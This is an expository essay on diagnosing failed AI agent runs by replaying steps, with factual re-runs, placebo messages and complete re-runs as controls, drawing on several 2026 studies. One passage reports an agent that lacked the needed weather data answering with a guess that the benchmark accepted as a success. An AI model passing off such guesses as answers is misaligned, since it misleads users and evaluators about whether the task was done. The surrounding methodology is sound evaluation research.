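Only runs in the first group have a point that an investigator could blame for the failure. In the second group, the agent was probably unable to do the task from the start, and in the third, the continuations were inconclusive. The planted faults were mild, such as altered evidence or a changed detail in a tool call. The researchers knew where they had planted each fault, but replay identified a point where failure had become more likely in only seven of the 50 cases.

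## What a rescued run shows about the step that was changed

An investigator forces a different action at step 12 of a failed run, and the run then succeeds. This suggests that step 12 caused the failure, but the agent might have succeeded on a second try without any change, or a change at some other step might have worked just as well. If the investigator also gave the agent advice, any message might have helped by prompting the agent to check its work.

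Four comparisons can test these possibilities:

| Comparison | What the investigator does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Factual re-run | repeats the original action at the same step and continues | whether the agent would have recovered anyway |
| Random step | makes the same kind of change at a randomly chosen step | whether the choice of step matters |
| Placebo message | inserts a similar message that says nothing useful | whether the content of the advice matters |
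| Complete re-run | starts the task again from the beginning | whether intervening is better than trying again |

### Recovering without the change

*ReplayRCA* scores a correction by subtracting the success rate of factual re-runs at the same step, with five continuations of each kind. This changes the picture for the run that ended with an inadequate email, which 13 models tried to correct:

| Forced action | Successes out of five | Factual re-run, successes out of five | Difference |
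|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 4 or 5 | 1 | +60 or +80 points |
| Step 34: look up order O-53716 | 3 | 0 | +60 points |
| Step 34: look up order O-13801 | 1 | 0 | +20 points |
| Step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 | 3 | −60 points |

The original refund at step 42 was correct. Three of the five re-runs that kept it succeeded, because the agent wrote the later email again and sometimes got it right. Re-runs with a harmless change at step 42 would probably have succeeded about as often, and an investigator who had not also re-run the original step could have blamed the refund for the failure.

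Factual re-runs, which repeat the agent's own action at a given step, succeeded 27.7% of the time from randomly chosen steps across all 62 failed runs, but only 4.5% of the time from the steps that Grok 4.7 chose to correct. Many of the random steps probably came before the agent's mistake, so the agent got to make that decision again, whereas a factual re-run from the mistake itself repeats the mistake. A corrected run therefore has to be compared with factual re-runs from the same step, since a single baseline for the whole run could be far too high or too low.

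Subtracting the success rate of the factual re-runs can also change which corrections look best. DeepSeek V4 Pro's corrections succeeded slightly more often than GPT-6.1 Sol's (53.2% compared with 50.6%), but their margin over the factual re-runs was smaller (42.3 points compared with 45.2). Neither gap is large enough to show that one model is better than the other.

### Several steps that would each do

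A factual re-run can't show that the chosen step was the only place to save the run. In the refund run, escalating at step 2 beats a factual re-run by 88 points, but reading the rules at step 1 would have saved the run just as often.

*ReplayRCA* describes an agent that skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. An investigator could make the agent read the policy or issue the right refund, and either change might rescue the run. The benchmark accepts either correction because it measures whether a correction works, not where the failure began.

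Its results suggest that this is common. When a model corrected the step that the other models chose most often, the average gain over factual re-runs was 48.1 points. Corrections at other steps gained an average of 30.5 points. The two averages come from different mixes of runs, so the steps themselves may not explain the gap. But a gain of 30 points at a less popular step is still substantial.

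In another test, GPT-6.1 Sol had to correct the last step of every run but could choose any action there. Its gain fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. Much of the remaining gain probably came from the 23% of runs where it would have picked the last step anyway, since models that chose the last step themselves succeeded 90% of the time. The choice of step clearly mattered here, but a rescue at the last step would be weak evidence that the agent went wrong there.

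### A good action or a well-chosen step

Rescuing a run requires choosing where to intervene and what to do there. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, tested these choices separately in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at temperature 0.7.

Zhang took 43 runs and selected four steps from each, spread over its length. At each of these 172 steps, the experiment forced the factual action and four alternatives, and continued 16 times from each action. It then did all of this a second time with new random numbers, to produce two independent sets of results, or banks. That makes

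43 × 4 × 5 × 16 × 2 = 27,520 continuations.

Thirty of the runs failed. In each, the investigator used a score to choose which step to change. One score was the model's confidence in what it had written, and the investigator changed the step where confidence was lowest. Another, called implicit credit, uses how likely an action looks once the outcome is known to estimate how much that action contributed. A third came from a larger model acting as judge. The investigator then used the first bank of continuations to find which alternative at the chosen step had succeeded most often, and the second bank to measure how well that alternative worked. Measuring with new continuations avoids overrating an alternative that was only lucky in the first bank.

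When steps were chosen by confidence, the alternatives succeeded 8.54 percentage points more often than factual re-runs at the same steps (adjusted interval 0.6 to 20.6). Choosing steps by implicit credit gave the same result, but the two methods chose the same step in 23 of the 30 runs, so the second result adds little independent evidence.

To test whether the choice of step mattered, Zhang picked steps at random and chose the alternative actions by the same rule. Steps chosen by confidence or implicit credit did only 3.33 points better than random ones (−2.1 to 13.3), and those chosen by the judge did 3.54 points better (0 to 9.0). The experiment therefore shows that changing the action helped, but not that the scores identified better steps to change. But thirty runs is a small sample, and the intervals include advantages large enough to be useful.

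This second comparison uses plain success rates, without subtracting the success rate of the factual re-runs at each step. A score could therefore do well by selecting steps from which the agent often recovers unaided, even if the alternatives there were no better than the original actions. The comparison also used only one random step per run, and a different set of random steps might have done better or worse.

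Zhang later repeated the test on the same 30 failures with new continuations, this time using the scores to choose from 1,324 steps. In the original data, picking the alternative with the most successes did 7.5 points better than taking the first one on the list (0.8 to 16.7). In the new data, the advantage was 0.8 points (−1.3 to 3.8). The second result doesn't refute the first, because the wider choice of steps may explain part of the change, but it makes the size of the benefit much less certain.

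### Where the gain comes from

A gain over the factual re-run can mean that the original action was poor, or that the investigator found an unusually good replacement. An identity in Zhang's paper separates the two. At one step, let

- F be the success rate after the factual action
- M be the average success rate over the alternatives, each counted equally
- S be the success rate after the alternative the investigator chose

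Adding and subtracting M gives

S − F = (S − M) − (F − M)

The first bracket is how much better the chosen alternative is than the average alternative. The second is the average contrast, which compares the factual action with the average alternative. It is negative if the factual action was worse, and a negative contrast increases the gain.

Here are two invented steps with four alternatives each:

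| | Step A | Step B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual action, F | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| The four alternatives | 0.90, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 |
| Average alternative, M | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Chosen alternative compared with the average, S − M | 0.45 | 0 |
| Average contrast, F − M | +0.15 | −0.30 |
| Gain from the chosen alternative, S − F | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Forcing the best alternative raises the chance of success by 0.30 at both step A and step B. At step A, the agent had already chosen better than the average alternative, and the investigator found one that was better still. At step B, any of the alternatives would have been an improvement. Only step B looks like a poor decision, but the investigator couldn't tell the two steps apart from the gain alone.

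The average contrast is meaningful only if nobody picks the alternatives to suit the comparison. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, which trains agents with such contrasts, warns that an alternative chosen after looking at the agent's actual action can make a bad decision look good. Suppose the agent's search succeeds 30% of the time, and the two other possible searches succeed 10% and 60% of the time. Picking between those two at random gives an average of 35%, so the agent's search looks 5 points worse. If the person choosing prefers an alternative that resembles the agent's search but is a little worse, and so picks the 10% one, the agent's search looks 20 points better. The paper's method therefore draws each alternative using only the history before the step.

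### Whether a second measurement agrees

An investigator who ranks the steps of a run by their average contrast should get roughly the same ranking from new continuations. Zhang's two banks make it possible to check this. The table compares the full second bank with different numbers of continuations from the first:

| Continuations per action in the first bank | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
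|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 |

The Pearson correlation uses the sizes of the effects, and the Spearman correlation uses only their order. More continuations made the sizes match much better between the two banks but did little for the order. This is probably because a few steps had large effects, which appeared in both banks, while most had effects near zero, whose order varied by chance. Even with 16 continuations per action, the contrast was distinguishable from zero at only three of the 172 steps.

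The order was more stable within a single run, where it matters for finding the step to blame. The four steps in each run form six pairs, or 258 pairs in all. In 108 of them, the two steps tied in at least one bank. The banks agreed on the order of 103 of the other 150 pairs (69%), compared with 50% by chance. So replay on this scale can pick out a step with a large effect, but a complete ranking of the steps would be mostly noise.

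### Starting the whole task again

A complete re-run needs no diagnosis, so it shows how much a second attempt achieves by itself. *Before the Fall* uses one as its baseline. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared complete re-runs with changes at single steps. They studied 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One) on tasks that involved using websites. All three used the model DeepSeek V4 Flash at a temperature of zero.

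The SymTrace software records each response from a model or tool. To return to a step, it restarts the system, checks that each request matches the record, and supplies the recorded response instead of calling the model again. From the chosen step on, the models and websites respond live.

In the guided method, a set of rules and a judge model check each step for signs of trouble, such as a violated instruction, repeated actions or an unresolved error. When the judge rates a problem as likely enough, SymTrace returns to that step, adds advice about the problem and lets the system continue by itself.

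| Method | Attempts allowed | Failed runs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention at the last step, no evidence about the fault | 1 | 1.31% |
| Intervention at a random step, no evidence about the fault | 1 | 3.73% |
| Complete re-run with a critic's advice | 3 | 3.73% |
| Complete re-run after reflecting on the failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Complete re-run | 3 | 6.90% |
| Advice at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |

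The guided method repaired almost three times as many runs in one attempt as complete re-runs did in up to three attempts, so extra attempts alone can't explain the difference. General feedback on the failed answer didn't help, since re-runs with reflection or criticism repaired fewer failures than plain re-runs.

But the guided method differed from the random-step comparison in two ways, because it chose the step and also gave advice based on the symptoms. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested these together. Two very different explanations would fit their results, as these invented success rates show:

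| Treatment | Measured | If the choice of step did the work | If the advice did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious step, with advice | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Suspicious step, no advice | not tested | 19% | 5% |
| Random step, with advice | not tested | 5% | 19% |
| Random step, no advice | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Alternatively, the advice may work only at the right step, in which case both middle rows would be low. Until someone tests those rows, the result is good evidence that the whole procedure works but weak evidence that the suspicious steps caused the failures.

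Restarting a run from an early step may also differ little from starting it over. When Luan and colleagues tested how well SymTrace reproduces failures, they restarted each run at the step that human annotators had marked as faulty. In 71% of the runs, only two or three recorded events came before that step, so nearly the whole run was generated again.

### Successes that don't last or don't count

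Luan and colleagues also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, without changing anything. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 runs had at least one failed repeat. Results varied even at a temperature of zero, partly because the websites could respond differently. In one replay of a failed run, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered in the original run.

The guided method repaired 108 runs (20.15%), each in a single attempt. If those repairs are as unstable as the ordinary successes, about half would fail when repeated. The method's average would still be a fair estimate, but explaining a particular failure requires more than one successful continuation.

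A re-run can succeed without fixing the original fault. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The original CrewAI run failed because the web pages it extracted did not contain the weather records. All three kinds of complete re-run lacked the records too. With reflection or criticism, the system replied that it couldn't determine the rate, which counted as a failure. In the plain re-run, it answered 30%, while admitting that it was relying on general historical patterns. The benchmark accepted this guess, so an investigator who looked only at the score would wrongly conclude that the re-run had repaired the failure.

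Repeated failures can also mislead, because a run may fail again for a different reason. A complete re-run reproduced the original failure only 68% of the time, according to a judge model that compared where and how each run went wrong. Replaying the run up to the faulty step raised this to 81%. Since complete re-runs rarely succeeded, many of the rest must have failed in a different way. If a correction removes the original fault and the agent then makes a new mistake, the score still shows a failure. When *VERSE* cuts a failed coding run down to the steps that matter, it guards against a similar confusion by accepting the shortened version only if the replay fails the same tests as the original.

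### When a fresh attempt works better

In *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, Jha (2026) applied three of these treatments to the same failed programs. A language model either wrote a program from scratch, rewrote the lines most likely to contain the bug, or rewrote the same number of lines elsewhere. Each treatment got 16 attempts per program. The programs were single answers to coding problems, not agent runs, so there were no tools or later decisions.

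To find the suspicious lines, Jha ran the tests and gave each line the score

n_f / √(N_f · (n_f + n_p))

where n_f and n_p are the numbers of failing and passing tests that execute the line, and N_f is the total number of failing tests. A line that every failing test and no passing test executes scores 1. This located a suitable set of lines in 177 of 488 failed programs from three models:

| Treatment | Attempts that succeeded | Programs repaired at least once | Attempts that left the program unchanged |
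|---|---|---|---|
| New program | 10.1% | 49 | 10.2% |
| Rewrite of the suspicious lines | 4.3% | 12 | 48.9% |
| Rewrite of other lines | 1.1% | 2 | 41.4% |

Rewriting the suspicious lines repaired 12 programs, while rewriting other lines repaired only two, which suggests that the location mattered. However, the difference wasn't statistically clear for any of the three models separately. Writing a new program worked much better than either kind of rewrite. In a later test on a fourth model, 11.9% of new programs succeeded, compared with 0.6% of rewrites.

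The suspicious lines may still have caused the failures. Almost half of the time, the model wrote exactly the same lines again, much as an agent often repeats its original action when an investigator resamples a step. Even among attempts that changed something, new programs succeeded more often (11.3% compared with 8.5%), probably because the model could try a different approach instead of fitting a few lines into an existing program. Restarting also helped in many of the coding-agent runs described earlier.

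Luan and colleagues found instead that a guided change did better than a complete re-run. Their systems received advice and could redo everything after the changed step, whereas the rewrites in Jha's experiment had to fit between fixed lines and came with no explanation of the bug. A complete re-run therefore shows whether intervening is worthwhile for a particular system and kind of change, but not which step or line caused the failure, because a fresh attempt can avoid the fault without anyone finding it.

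### Placebo messages and advice at the wrong step

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses controls that resemble the two untested rows in the comparison by Luan and colleagues. Its method looks for errors in silent failures, where a run ends badly without an obvious sign of what went wrong. A model names a suspected step and proposes a repair, and the agent runs again with that repair. If the new run succeeds, the method uses this as evidence to refine its answer about which step was at fault. On four sets of labelled failures, it located the errors more accurately than other methods that used the same model to examine the runs. This supports the method as a way to predict the labels, though the labels can be wrong about what caused a failure.

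Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that the repair is a message inserted into the recorded conversation, and that the controls are a placebo and an intervention at the wrong step. A placebo message at the suspected step tests whether the content of the advice matters. If "Please continue with the task" rescues as many runs as an explanation of the error, the rescues can't be credited to the explanation. Giving the advice at the wrong step tests whether the location matters. If the advice works equally well there, the rescue provides little evidence about the suspected step, and the agent may have needed the information only at some point before the end.

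A placebo has to match the real message in everything except its useful content. When an investigator replaces part of a history with neutral text, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend keeping the same length and number of turns. The apparent source matters too. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, an experiment they cite, models became 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a wrong claim when the same words appeared under a different role, such as a user or a tool, instead of as the model's own thought. If the real advice comes from the user and the placebo appears among the agent's own notes, a difference in their effects could be due to the source alone.

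The repairs and controls must also use the same sampling settings. Lin and colleagues ran their repairs at a temperature of 0, but ran the placebo and wrong-step controls at 0.2. Unless the comparison also includes repairs at 0.2, part of any difference could come from the temperature.

Advice written for one step may also make no sense at another. For example, an agent can't check the date in the file it just opened if it hasn't opened one. If such advice fails, it may be because the advice doesn't fit the step, not because of where the step is in the run. To avoid this, the investigator can give the same model the same information about the failed run, have it write new advice for the randomly chosen step, and compare each kind of advice with a placebo given at the same step.
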